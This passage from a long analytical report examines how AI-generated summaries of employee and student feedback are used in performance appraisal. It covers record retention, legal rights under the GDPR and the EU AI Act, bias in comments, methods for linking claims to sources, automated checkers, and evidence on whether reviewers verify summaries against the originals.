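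The paper also gives no figure for how often anyone opened the originals. It acknowledges automation bias and describes training evaluators to treat the summary as a starting point. Yet it also suggests that awards committees could consult a concise summary "rather than reviewing hundreds of raw student comments". This would save a lot of time. In an earlier study that the paper cites, instructors took 27.5 minutes on average to analyse one set of course comments. At that rate, each committee member would need five and a half hours for a candidate with 12 courses. But a committee that follows the suggestion is using the summary as a substitute for the comments, and a candidate who loses an award because of a bad summary will probably never find out.

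### What a later check needs

An employee may dispute a summary months after the appraisal. By then a colleague may have edited a comment, and the vendor may have switched to another model. Running the software again would not show what the reviewer read, because the model chooses its words partly at random. An employer that wants to be able to check the summary has to keep a copy of it and of the records as they stood when the software produced it.

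| What to keep | Why a later checker needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact records the software used, in their original order, and a list of those it left out | To see whether a claim had support at the time, and whether a filter explains an omission |
| The summary as generated | To tell the model's errors from the reviewer's |
| The model version, the prompt and settings such as temperature | To find other summaries with the same fault |
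| The reviewer's edits, and any text copied into the review | To see what the reviewer corrected or let stand |
| The date of each item, and the date for deleting it | To establish what the reviewer could have read before deciding |

The first item is the hardest, because staff files keep changing. Universities had a solution before language models. In California State University's *Article 15 Evaluation* (2026), a bargaining draft of the evaluation rules in its faculty contract, each evaluation has its own file, which closes on a set date. After that, a committee must approve most new material, and it can approve only material that was not available earlier. The faculty member receives a copy, and the file goes back to the first review committee for comment before anyone higher up considers the addition. An employer could likewise wait until a file closes to generate its summary, and regenerate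 it whenever the file reopens. It would lose or at least delay some late feedback.

Trakstar, an appraisal product, works very differently. A manager writing a review can click a button to summarise all the notes on one competency, such as communication. According to Trakstar's *Manager Guide*, only that manager can see the summary, and only during the session, because the software does not save it to the employee's record. But the manager can copy any part of it into the review, so a sentence written by the model may stay in the file for years as the manager's own judgment. The manager can also click "Retry" for a new version and use whichever fits the rating they had in mind. The button appears once the notes total 20 words, so the summary may rest on one colleague's remark.

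If a manager pastes text from the summary into the review, the software should at least record what the manager copied, because that text will remain even if the summary isn't saved. Otherwise, there is a case for not saving the summary. An unchecked text about an employee can do no harm later if it no longer exists, and the employer has less sensitive data to protect.

The law may also require the employer to keep the summary. California's Civil Rights Council, in its rules on employment discrimination, extended the period for which employers must keep personnel records from two years to four, and required them to keep data from automated-decision systems too (Data Protection Report, *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements*, 2025). The law firm Duane Morris notes that this includes any data used in such a system or resulting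 from it. The rules also cover systems that only help a person decide, so a summary that a manager reads before deciding on a promotion seems to count. If it does, a Californian employer with a tool like Trakstar's would have to find its own way to save the summaries.

The GDPR, by contrast, forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. An employer can reconcile the two requirements by setting a separate retention period for each item. Model versions and standard prompts contain no personal data, so the employer can keep them indefinitely. Peer comments are the most sensitive, and the employer could delete them once the time for challenging the appraisal has passed, or after four years where the Californian rules apply.

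### When the reviewer may not read the records

Employers often have good reasons to keep some records from a reviewer, which means that the reviewer cannot check claims that draw on them.

The most common reason for withholding records from the reviewer is a promise of anonymity to colleagues. The simplest compromise is to show the reviewer quotations without names. This may work in a large department, but in a team of five, perhaps only one person dealt with the supplier who failed, and a quotation that mentions the supplier identifies its writer. Removing the mention protects the colleague but makes the delay look like the employee's fault, which is the distortion the reviewer should catch. Another option is to require a minimum number of contributors, much as Texas A&M skips small sections, but this leaves people in small teams without a summary. An employer can also give up anonymity.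 The CFA/CSU's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2022), which covers faculty at California State University, keeps the regular student surveys anonymous but admits any other student comment to the file only with the student's name. Named comments are easy to follow up, but people with criticisms may keep quiet.

Another option is to have a cleared third person, such as an HR officer outside the team, read everything and tell the reviewer which claims have support. This preserves anonymity and context, but it takes staff time, and the reviewer has to trust a check they can't repeat. *We have developed a way to screen student feedback*, published in The Conversation, gives some idea of the workload. At Queensland University of Technology in 2021, software screened more than 100,000 student comments for abuse, and trained staff read the roughly 7,000 it flagged. Comparing a summary with a whole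 set of comments would take longer per case than deciding whether one comment is abusive.

Permissions can also lead two people in a calibration meeting to read different summaries of the same employee without knowing it. This could happen with Personio's tool, which protects confidential notes by leaving out whatever the viewer may not see. A tool that summarised everything for everyone would be worse, because it would reveal the substance of restricted records and make claims that the reader could not verify. The employer could instead open the records to everyone who takes part in the decision, though more people would then read sensitive material. California State University's contract draft takes this approach with electronically stored student surveys, allowing them in the personnel file only if the evaluators have secure access to them. For a calibration meeting, the best arrangement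 is probably a single summary of the records that everyone present may open, with someone cleared to see the other records deciding whether they would change the assessment.

Redacting a record can take weeks. Under Boise State University's *Student Course Evaluation Comment Redaction Policy* (2020), instructors can ask the university to remove student comments that harass, threaten or defame them, that concern matters other than their teaching, or that refer to protected characteristics such as race or sex. An assistant provost normally decides within ten business days, and an appeal can take another 14. The instructor's dean may learn that a comment was removed but not what it said, although the policy also has the assistant provost consult the dean or a deputy before deciding.

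The policy does not cover AI summaries. A summary generated before the redaction may still contain a paraphrase of the removed comment. The university could delay all summaries until the redaction period ends, but this might delay the appraisal by weeks. It could also generate a new summary after each redaction, but reviewers may already have read the old one. In either case, an office outside the appraisal should keep a sealed copy of the original comment, or nobody could later settle a dispute about whether removing it was right.

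Texas A&M has software set abusive comments aside before it summarises. This is faster, but the software may also catch legitimate complaints, because a student who reports harassment by an instructor is likely to use some of the same words as a student who harasses one. Boise State's policy sends allegations of misconduct to investigators, and an automatic filter needs a similar route. In *Where's the harm?*, a study at a large Australian university, a screening system flagged 4,258 of 62,049 comments, or 6.9%, as potentially harmful and in need of review. At that rate, Texas A&M would have had to review nearly 10,000 comments in 2023–24. Texas A&M's paper does not report how many comments the software flagged, or how many of those were fair criticism.

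Some universities let only the instructor read students' open-ended comments. The committee report accompanying the *Resolution on Student Perceptions of Learning Experience*, which California Polytechnic State University's Academic Senate adopted in June 2026, names Cal Poly Pomona, the University of Houston and Florida State University as examples. An AI summary for the promotion committee would undermine such a rule, because it would bring the comments back into the decision in a form that nobody on the committee could check. The university could give the summary only to the instructor, and the committee would then lose whatever was useful in the comments. Or it could let the instructor release the summary and the comments together. But instructors with good comments would release them, and committees would soon draw conclusions about those who did not.

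### A faithful summary of biased comments

These universities restrict comments largely because of bias, which comparing a summary with its sources cannot remove. The Cal Poly Academic Senate report collects the evidence. In an experiment by Mitchell and Martin with identical online courses, students commented on the instructor's appearance and personality far more often when the instructor had a woman's name. Storage and colleagues analysed more than 14 million reviews of professors and found the words "brilliant" and "genius" two to three times as often for men as for women, in every field they studied. The committee was arguing for reform. It acknowledges older research defending student ratings as valid, but gives more weight to recent experiments, which can separate the effect of gender from differences in teaching.

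Suppose that five students in a class of 30 call a woman "cold", but would not have said so of a man who taught the same way. The summary "Several students found her unapproachable" would be accurate, and a reviewer who checked the comments would find support for it. The summary may even do more harm than the comments. Most reviewers will recognise prejudice in a comment that mocks an instructor's accent and ignore it, but they have no reason to ignore it once the summary has turned it into "some students had difficulty with her delivery".

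The Cal Poly report warns that a single vivid comment can sway a reader too much, and Chamberland and colleagues argue that summaries reduce the influence of such outliers. They may well be right about a lone hostile student, but a prejudice that many students share will appear as a theme and look more credible because so many expressed it. Replacing names can keep the model from adding a bias of its own, like the one Rickman found in Gemma's summaries of care records, but it doesn't remove the students' prejudice, because they knew whom they were writing about.

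Better survey questions may help a little. A motion to drop open questions from Cal Poly's survey failed in committee by five votes to three, and the members then agreed unanimously to keep them with narrower prompts. Their sample survey has only one open question, which asks how the parts of the course fitted together and tells students not to comment on the instructor's personal characteristics. But Owen, De Bruin and Wu found in 2024 that structured prompts made comments more specific and constructive without reducing gender bias. A reviewer who wants to allow for bias therefore has to read the original comments, particularly when a summary makes claims about someone's manner or personality.

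### The appraised person as a checker

In the deadline example, the employee would immediately notice that the summary omits the supplier. Few others could, and nobody has a stronger motive to look. Her check is incomplete because she is unlikely to object to undeserved praise or a missing complaint, but she can find the errors that would harm her. She needs to see the summary and the records in time to respond.

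Article 15 of the GDPR, a European law, entitles her to a copy of the personal data her employer holds about her. The EU Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and the same reasoning should apply to a colleague's comments and to a saved AI summary of them. But the copy must not harm other people's rights, so the employer may edit comments to protect the colleagues who wrote them. The employer also has a month to answer, and sometimes longer, so the calibration meeting may be over before she receives the copy. She also can't get a copy of a summary that the software never saved.

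Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. "Often misses deadlines" is inaccurate if the records show only one missed deadline, so the employee can ask for a correction. The supplier's failure could go into an added statement. A colleague's opinion that she is disorganised is harder to correct, because the record is accurate as long as the colleague holds that opinion.

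The AI Act adds a right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask the employer to explain what part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not include access to the source records, although it would be hard to explain a rating without referring to them. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR does not already give a right to an explanation. The GDPR's right is tied to automated decisions, so Article 86 may matter most when a manager actually made the decision but relied on an AI summary.

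Employees may not be able to use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the postponement to December 2027 concerns duties in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so an employee could argue that it already applies. An employer could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

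The CFA/CSU agreement for California faculty has better timing, because at each level of review it gives them a copy of the recommendation and the written reasons before the file moves up. They then have ten calendar days from receiving the review to submit a rebuttal, according to the union's advice in the California Faculty Association's *Faculty Rights Tip*. They can also write rebuttals to student evaluations, for instance because of bias. Few employees elsewhere have a right to have their rebuttals read, but these evaluators "must review such written rebuttals when reviewing underlying student course evaluations".

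That wording leaves a gap when committees use AI summaries. A committee that reads only a summary is arguably not reviewing the "underlying" evaluations, and could conclude that it need not read the rebuttal. That would defeat the rule's purpose, but the parties could easily prevent it by requiring committees that read a summary to read the rebuttal too. They have had the chance, because the agreement's printed term ended in June 2025 and they were still exchanging drafts of the article in July 2026. In its June draft, the university kept the duty to read rebuttals but rejected union proposals to exclude surveys that the faculty member and the department's committee consider flawed by bias, and to let faculty leave out courses with low response rates.

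Vendors have made quite different choices about what employees see. In Small Improvements, another appraisal product, the AI condenses the manager's written assessment. Small Improvements' *[AI] Viewing Manager Summaries in Reviews* states that employees can never see these summaries, while HR and everyone above the manager can. This could be a problem even if the employee receives the full assessment, because senior managers, who know her least, might read only the summary, and she could not tell them that it had changed the manager's meaning. The manager can turn points from the summary into topics for a one-to-one meeting. The employee sees these topics by default, so she may learn whichever parts of the summary the manager selects.

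Trakstar lets employees see the notes instead. According to its *Employee Guide*, they can open the notes on each competency and generate their own summary for their self-review. An employee can therefore check the notes but not the summary her manager read, which may differ from hers even if the notes are the same. If she thinks a summary is inaccurate, the guide advises her to try again, write the self-review in her own words, or take wider concerns to her manager or HR.

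Idaho State University's undated form, *Informed Consent for AI Collaboration and Use of Personal Information*, comes closer to letting the person being appraised check the AI's work. Under it, administrators try to remove personal details from documents before giving them to an AI tool, and attach the redacted copies to the final report that the faculty member receives. The faculty member can then see what the model was given and whether the redaction removed something important. However, the form does not provide for a copy of the model's unedited output, and the documents arrive only with the finished report. Faculty can refuse the use of AI altogether, but they cannot withdraw consent once the administrator's review has begun.

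Access to the records may also affect whether employees regard an appraisal as fair, though the evidence is indirect. *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) summarises a review of nine studies of AI in performance evaluation, published between 2019 and 2025. Employees did not automatically see more accurate systems as fairer. Their views depended more on whether they understood how the system reached its results, could question the reasoning and had a part in introducing it. Reading the records behind a summary would plausibly help with the first two, but the article does not compare employees who had such access with those who did not. It is also a short account by a doctoral candidate and gives no effect sizes. Even a clear effect on perceived fairness would not show that access makes summaries more accurate, since employees may trust a process more because they could check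 it, even if they never do.

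## Linking each claim in a summary to its source

A reviewer with access to the source records still has to find the right one. If a file holds 40 comments and the summary says "Colleagues report that she often misses deadlines", the reviewer might have to read all 40 to check that sentence. A *source link* shortens the search by connecting a claim to the passage that should support it. A person or a program then has to do a *support check*, which means judging whether the passage supports the claim.

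### From records to linked claims

The software divides the records into passages, such as single comments or sentences, and numbers them. The model writes the summary, and the software links each sentence to the relevant passages by number. The software then splits the sentences into separate claims, because part of a sentence can be right and the rest wrong. For example, "She runs meetings well but often misses deadlines" needs at least two checks. A person or a program compares each claim with its passages, which appear beside it on the screen.

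Splitting a sentence can remove words that need checking. If the software reduces the deadline sentence to "She misses deadlines", the claim no longer includes how often it happened or how many people reported it, and a comment about one late delivery may pass as support. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps attributions and hedges when it splits sentences. For each claim, it searches the sources for sentences that have a similar meaning or share enough words. A language model then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. The last label fits the deadline example because one missed deadline does not establish "often", but does not contradict it either, since others may not have been recorded.

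### Three ways to make the links

The simplest method is to have the model cite passage numbers as it writes the summary. This takes one pass and little extra software. But the model predicts a passage number the same way it predicts any other word, so it can cite a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim, or leave the number out.

Software can also add links after the summary is written, by searching the records for a passage that matches each claim. This works even if the tool that wrote the summary doesn't provide links. But the search returns the closest match even if that passage doesn't support the claim. For "often misses deadlines", it would return the comment about the one missed deadline, and the link would make the claim look sound.

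*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of short factual claims, links written during generation scored 94% for correctness but included only 27% of the sources they should have. Links attached afterwards scored 75% for correctness and included 74% of the sources. On scientific texts the two methods did about equally well. Human raters found citations that were invented or came from outside the reference sources in 41% of outputs with links written during generation, and in 37% of those with links attached afterwards. Newer models should do better. In a staff file, a program can also reject any citation number that matches no record, but a real number that points to the wrong comment is harder to catch.

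Software can also add links after the summary is written, for whichever phrases the reader wants to check. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the reader selects any phrase in the finished text and the software finds the source passages that support it. The software first rewrites the phrase so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers", because a search for "they" could match anyone. The reader can then check one detail without going through the sources for the whole sentence. In a staff file, though, a reviewer who selects only "misses deadlines" from "often misses deadlines" may get a passage that supports those two words and never check whether it happens often.

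A third approach chooses the source passages first and then writes the summary from them. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had a model pick out important passages from several news articles, group them into planned sentences, and write one sentence from each group. The chosen passages then served as the links. They averaged 75 tokens per sentence, against 844 for a system that cited whole articles, and people needed 22 seconds for a check instead of 47. However, the share of fully supported sentences also fell, from 89.3% to 79.9%. The model had often added a detail from just outside the chosen passage, so the evidence was in the article but not in the linked passage.

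Guan (2026), a researcher at the bank UBS, goes further in *Attributable by Construction*. The model must copy out a quotation for every claim, and an ordinary program searches the source for those words and discards the claim if it finds no good match. Every sentence in the finished summary therefore leads to a real passage, however badly the model performs. But the passage may not support the sentence. The model can misread it, or fill in the wrong name or date when it rewrites the claim to stand alone. The program can match the quotation to the wrong place, which is a risk in a file where five people have written "great job". The program can also merge two claims that differ slightly, and the final check of whether the passage supports the claim can be wrong.

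Guan compared choosing the evidence first with running the same system and attaching the links afterwards. Choosing the evidence first did not make summaries more accurate, but it guaranteed the link to the source and let people verify each claim 3.4 times as fast.

Matching quotations against the records takes little effort and catches many errors, even without the rest of such a system. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a program to compare 1,340 AI-generated quotations with their sources. The program flagged 84 as partial or weak matches, and when the researchers checked these by hand, they found that 79 were wrong. The model had made up 37 of them and attributed another 36 to the wrong source. The researchers did not hand-check the quotations that passed, so the number of errors the program missed is unknown.

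### Link recall and link precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of citation quality for search engines that write answers with citations. Both can be applied to the links in a summary. *Link recall* is the share of claims that their links fully support, and *link precision* is the share of links that support their claim.

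Suppose a summary of an employee's year contains 12 claims and 18 links. The linked passages fully support 10 of the claims, so link recall is 10/12, or 83%. Twelve of the links support their claims, so link precision is 12/18, or 67%. One of the two unsupported claims has no link at all. The other is "often misses deadlines", which links to the comment about the supplier. The other five bad links are attached to true claims that also have good links, so they waste the reviewer's time but do not hide an error.

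A vendor should report both recall and precision, because software could reach a high recall by linking every claim to every comment, but its precision would be very low. Neither figure shows which claims lack support. At a recall of 83%, the two unsupported claims could be harmless ones about an employee's taste in presentation templates or serious ones about her reliability.

Sometimes passages support a claim only when taken together. If one colleague praises an employee's reports and another her presentations, neither comment alone supports "Colleagues praise her reports and presentations". Liu and colleagues count both links as good in such a case, but they score whole sentences, so one unsupported detail makes the sentence fail. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) argues for scoring each claim separately, which would also show the reviewer which part of a sentence to correct.

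A stricter definition of precision would do harm in appraisal. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system for writing fact-checking articles in which the links on a sentence count as precise only if removing any one of them would leave the sentence unsupported. A program in the system deletes links that fail this test, though the system still scored only 34% on both measures. If three colleagues independently report the same problem, any one of their comments is enough to show that it occurred, so such a program could delete two of the three links. The reviewer would then see only one colleague's complaint, even though the file contains three.

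### The missed deadline, with a link

In the deadline example, a link to the colleague's comment helps with only part of the summary's sentence.

| Words in the summary | What the reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|
| "misses deadlines" | The whole comment, including the supplier |
| "often" | The number of separate missed deadlines in the records |
| "Colleagues report" | The number of colleagues who mentioned one, and the number who commented at all |

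If the software shows only the words "one deadline slipped", the link makes things worse, because the reviewer now has what looks like proof of the summary's claim. The full comment shows that only one deadline slipped and that the supplier caused the delay. Short quotations saved time in the experiments above, but for a staff file the software should show the whole comment by default, with the relevant words highlighted.

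"Colleagues" needs a count, because a link to one comment cannot show whether others agree. "One of eight colleagues" would correct the false impression. Guan's system could help with the count, since it merges matching claims from different documents and keeps the passages behind each. Software that compares texts by meaning treats "30 killed" and "47 killed" as nearly the same, so the system also checks that each claim implies the other. Without that check, the precision of its merges fell from 90% to 71%. For statements that several news articles supported, the system's recall of the sources was 64%, a large improvement on 38%, but a count of colleagues based on it would often be too low. "Often" needs a count of events as well, because two colleagues may have described the same late delivery.

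Counting can also introduce a bias. Guan's system ranks a claim as more important if it appears in more documents, which is sensible for news. In a staff file, this ranking could exclude something that only one person could have known, such as the supplier's failure.

### Finding what the summary leaves out

Links start from the summary, so a reviewer cannot use them to find a comment that the summary leaves out. A *reverse view* lists the passages in the records that no claim links to. If the claims link to 25 of the 40 comments, the reviewer can look through the other 15.

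Most of those 15 may be thank-yous and repetitions, so it would help to list the important ones first. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a program to do this for hospital records. From summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, it learned to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include. It then lists the high-ranking sentences that an AI summary does not cover. Two doctors reviewed its output for 25 hospital admissions. It found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting those that at least one doctor confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on a language model throughout. A check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

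An employer could train a similar program on its old performance reviews, but the program would learn to mention what managers used to mention and would pick up any habit of describing men's achievements more fully than women's. Hospitals have better examples to train on, because clinicians broadly agree on what a summary of an admission should contain.

The reverse view would also miss the supplier, because the summary uses half of the comment about the deadline and so the comment would not appear on the list. Catching this omission requires testing single facts. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) replaces one fact in the source with another of the same type, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures how much the probability a model assigns to the summary's wording falls. In the deadline example, "a supplier failed" might become "a server failed". If the probability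 hardly moves, the summary probably doesn't contain the fact. The paper tests the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with the fact present in one summary of each pair and missing from the other. The method gave a useful signal, but the result also depended on how the summary was worded, so it is not yet a reliable detector. For now, showing the whole comment is the simpler remedy.

### A correct link may not explain the claim

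A cited passage can support a claim even if the model didn't use the passage to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a link correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany might state this from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree, which would make the link correct but unfaithful.

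Researchers tested Command R+, a model built to answer questions with citations. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents, and asked the questions again. If the model now cited one of these documents for the phrase, they took this as a sign that it was matching words and not using evidence. When the phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited an altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. The paper's abstract reports this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates the result because the researchers had altered the documents to attract a citation. The experiment shows that added phrases could lead one 2024 model to cite a document, but not how often its ordinary citations were unfaithful.

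A model has no memory of a particular employee, so the Berlin problem is smaller in appraisal. But it has seen many performance reviews in training, so it might write "a strong team player" because the phrase is common in them, and then link it to a comment thanking the employee for some help. A reviewer can still use the link to check whether a claim is true, but the link does not show what led the model to write it, so it doesn't help an employee who asks why the summary called her unreliable. A better test is to remove the linked comment and generate the summary several more times. If the claim keeps coming back and no other record supports it, the comment was probably not the reason for it.

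### A test with 60 documents

Summary Verification Space, a system from Xu, Liu and colleagues, combines most of these techniques on one screen. The summary is on the left, with each sentence coloured to show how many of its claims are supported, contradicted or short of evidence. The source documents appear as cards on a large canvas, with lines connecting them to the summary. One layout orders the cards by how closely they match each part of the summary. A second layout groups similar documents together, which can reveal a topic that the summary omits. In the paper's demonstration, a summary of 60 business and science articles barely covered a cluster of 26 articles.

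In the user test, 18 people used both layouts and a plain list of documents. They answered ten questions about each collection of 60 news articles. On average, they got 6.33 right with the list and 8.61 with either layout. The layout ordered by the summary cut the time from 12.25 minutes to 8.24.

Nearly all the improvement came from questions about which topics and documents mattered. Neither layout made people significantly better at finding a claim that lacked evidence. The overall difference in finding a contradicted claim was not significant either, though the layout that grouped similar documents had a modest advantage over the list. When people had to select every document that counted for or against a sentence, the layout ordered by the summary made them more confident but no more accurate. All three versions had the same links, labels and highlights, so the test does not show how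 much the links helped.

A map of this kind could be useful to a university with hundreds of student comments per instructor, but a manager with eight peer comments can see them all in a list.

### Letting a program check the links

Checking every link by hand takes time, so vendors have a strong incentive to automate it. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as an automatic checker on summaries of 522 customer-support cases at Airbnb. They compared its judgments, and those of human annotators on the same summaries, with an expert auditor's. GPT-4o beat the annotators on most measures and worked about 15 times faster.

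When judging whether a summary was true to the conversation, GPT-4o agreed with the expert in 93.5% of cases and the annotators in 92.9%. But together with the other results, these figures imply that only about 5% of the summaries were untrue to the conversation, so even a program that approved every summary would have agreed with the expert about 95% of the time.

The more useful figures apparently measure how well each caught the untruthful summaries. GPT-4o found 73% of them and the annotators 46%. Of the summaries GPT-4o flagged, 41% were untruthful, against 33% for the annotators. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 summaries were untruthful, GPT-4o would catch about 36, miss 14 and wrongly flag about 52 good ones. That makes it a reasonable way to choose which summaries a person should check first, but the lack of a flag is a poor reason to trust a summary. GPT-4o is an old model now, and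 an employer would need to test a current one on its own files.

*The Stability Trap*, by Shergadwala (2026) of the HR software company Workday, is closer to appraisal. Four models generated performance reviews and career statements from 80 invented employee profiles, and the same four then judged whether the texts followed their instructions. Each judge assessed every text 90 times. Its verdicts were the same more than 99% of the time, but its explanations often differed. When the judges checked whether a review stayed under 200 words, the most common word count appeared in only about 19% of the explanations. When they counted the project examples in a review, the explanations matched 96% of the time.

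Part of the instability comes from the method, which can treat two differently worded versions of the same reason as different reasons. That does not explain the word counts, since 185 and 192 cannot both be right. The study also tested whether texts followed instructions, not whether sources supported them, and a judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for everything it can verify, and models only for judgments about meaning. For the deadline sentence, a model could identify which comments describe a missed deadline, and a program could then count the comments and their writers. A reviewer should be wary of a checker that gives the same confident verdict every time, and should read the passage before the checker's explanation.

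### Showing the evidence instead of a summary

Dellarocas (2026), a professor of information systems at Boston University, argues in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* that linking and checking would matter less if reviewers saw the evidence itself. When AI writes the narrative, good and bad evidence come out in the same confident prose, and readers can no longer tell a careful assessment from a vague one. Dellarocas would instead use AI to find examples of an employee's work. A promotion committee would read the memo in which an employee spotted a flawed assumption, rather than a sentence about her "strategic thinking". Each item would link to its original, employees would choose which items to include, and the AI would never suggest a rating.

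No summary could then present one late delivery as a habit. But the software still has to choose a few documents out of hundreds, so it can omit the one that matters, and a reverse view showing every document it left out would be very long. Employees who choose their own evidence will tend to leave out their failures. Some good work, such as calming an angry client on the phone, also produces no document, and a colleague's comment may be the only record of it.

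Reading the documents also takes time, for which Dellarocas gives no figure. Ten documents of 600 words each take about 25 minutes at 240 words a minute, so a manager with 13 staff would need nearly five and a half hours to read ten for each person. If eight managers in a calibration meeting each read the documents for 40 employees, they would spend 133 hours between them.

Peer comments are far shorter. Eight comments of 80 words take less than three minutes to read. Checking 12 linked claims would take more than four, even at the 22 seconds per check that Slobodkin and colleagues measured with short quotations. For a file of that size, the reviewer may as well read the comments instead of the summary.

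## Whether reviewers check summaries against the sources

Stored records and good links protect an employee only if a reviewer opens them. No published study appears to have measured how often managers open them when reading an AI summary of a staff file. The nearest evidence comes from medical schools, where instructors edit AI drafts of feedback on students. Most of the other evidence is about people looking things up for themselves, and they left most sources unopened.

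### A trial at Yale

The study closest to appraisal is a randomised trial at Yale School of Medicine, *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students* (Talwalkar, 2026). In spring 2025, first-year students practised interviewing people who played patients. An instructor and three other students watched each interview and gave spoken feedback, which the instructor later wrote up. The researchers randomly assigned six of the 13 instructors to write their notes unaided. The other seven left a phone in the room running Abridge, a program doctors use to transcribe appointments. GPT-4o summarised the feedback from each transcript, and the instructor edited the summary before submitting it.

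To measure accuracy, the researchers picked eight unedited summaries at random and split them into 117 claims about what a student had done. One member of the team compared each claim with the transcript and found eight mischaracterisations and two fabrications. One of the mischaracterisations and both fabrications remained in the notes that the instructors submitted.

The abstract says that editing corrected most of the errors, and it did correct seven of the ten. But the abstract doesn't mention that the instructors missed both invented events in the sample. Fabrications might be expected to be easier to catch, because they have no basis in the transcript. The instructors had given the feedback themselves, so they may have noticed when the summary twisted their words but not when it invented a remark they might have made to any student. The result may also be luck. If all ten errors were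 equally hard to spot, there would be a one in 15 chance that the three remaining errors included both fabrications.

The trial measured which errors remained after editing, but not how the instructors edited. The paper doesn't report whether any of them went back to a transcript. Instructors may have removed some errors while shortening the notes, without noticing that the passages were wrong. The median length fell from 344 words to about 313. The instructors also seem to have kept much of the AI's wording, since raters who didn't know the notes' origin correctly identified 58 of the 62 edited notes as AI-assisted.

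Eight summaries are far too few for a reliable error rate, and they came from at most seven instructors, so one careless or careful editor could have changed the result. GPT-4o is also an old model. The notes were about students in a practice session, with no pay or promotion at stake, which might have made the instructors less careful than a manager. But the instructors also had advantages, since they had been in the room, submitted 59 of the 62 notes the same day, and knew that researchers would read them. A manager summarising a year of other people's comments cannot rely on memory in the same way. According to the paper, these instructors were also diligent, and others might not be.

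### Reviewed drafts and the time they take

*From Data to Dialogue* (2026), a presentation at an emergency medicine conference, describes an AI system that drafts letters from the committee that judges doctors in specialist training, telling each doctor how they are progressing. The model receives written evaluations, procedure logs, attendance figures and notes of the committee's discussion, all with identifying details removed. Faculty must review every draft and have full control over the final text. Faculty reported that the letters took much less time to produce, and the trainees found them clearer and more personal.

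This is very close to staff appraisal, but the presentation reports no measure of checking, such as how often faculty opened the evaluations behind a draft, or how many errors they found or missed. An outsider can conclude from "mandatory human review" only that somebody approved each letter. The time saved could have come from typing less, which would be harmless, or from reading fewer of the evaluations.

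In another medical pilot, the doctors did check everything and saved no time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) had three physicians review AI-drafted reports on 24 patients, with each patient's charts shown next to the text. The physicians rated the drafts about as good as their own writing, but the reviews took as long as before. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox" because the physicians could not delegate responsibility for the patient and so had to verify even accurate drafts in full. A pilot with three doctors cannot establish a general rule, but a large drop in review time after an employer introduces summaries is a reason to ask which part of the work has shrunk.

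Reviewers can check a long list of claims if that is their job. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two evaluation staff independently worked through 507 findings that an AI agent had made about the impact of ten scholars' research (a median of 44.5 per scholar), and could accept, edit or reject each one. The material resembles a faculty review, but the researchers gave the staff a workbook for the task and timed them. These conditions are very different from those of a manager who has only been told to "use the summary responsibly."

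### What is known about managers

Vendors of HR software could easily find out whether reviewers check summaries against the sources. In Lattice, for example, a reviewer opens a performance summary beside the review form and clicks "Sources" to see the feedback behind it. A vendor could count these clicks and divide them by the number of summaries managers opened. A click does not prove that anyone read the comments, but a very low figure would show that most managers were not checking.

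Some products collect users' opinions of their summaries. Lattice's users can vote a trend in the feedback up or down as helpful or unhelpful, and Trakstar has "like" and "dislike" buttons. These votes are a poor substitute for checking the sources, because a manager may like a summary that is well written or matches their own opinion without opening any of them.

The available surveys ask about AI in management more generally. TechNave's *Managers are now using AI to decide promotions and firings* describes a poll by Resume Builder, a careers website, in which most managers said they reviewed AI recommendations before making a final decision, but 21% said they often or always let AI decide without human input. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) pointed out that the data do not show exactly how managers used the tools. Some may only have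 been organising material for performance reviews. Only a third of those using AI for such decisions said they had received formal training in what it can and cannot do.

Even the managers who said they reviewed the AI's recommendations may not have checked any sources, since someone can "review" a recommendation by reading it and finding it sensible.

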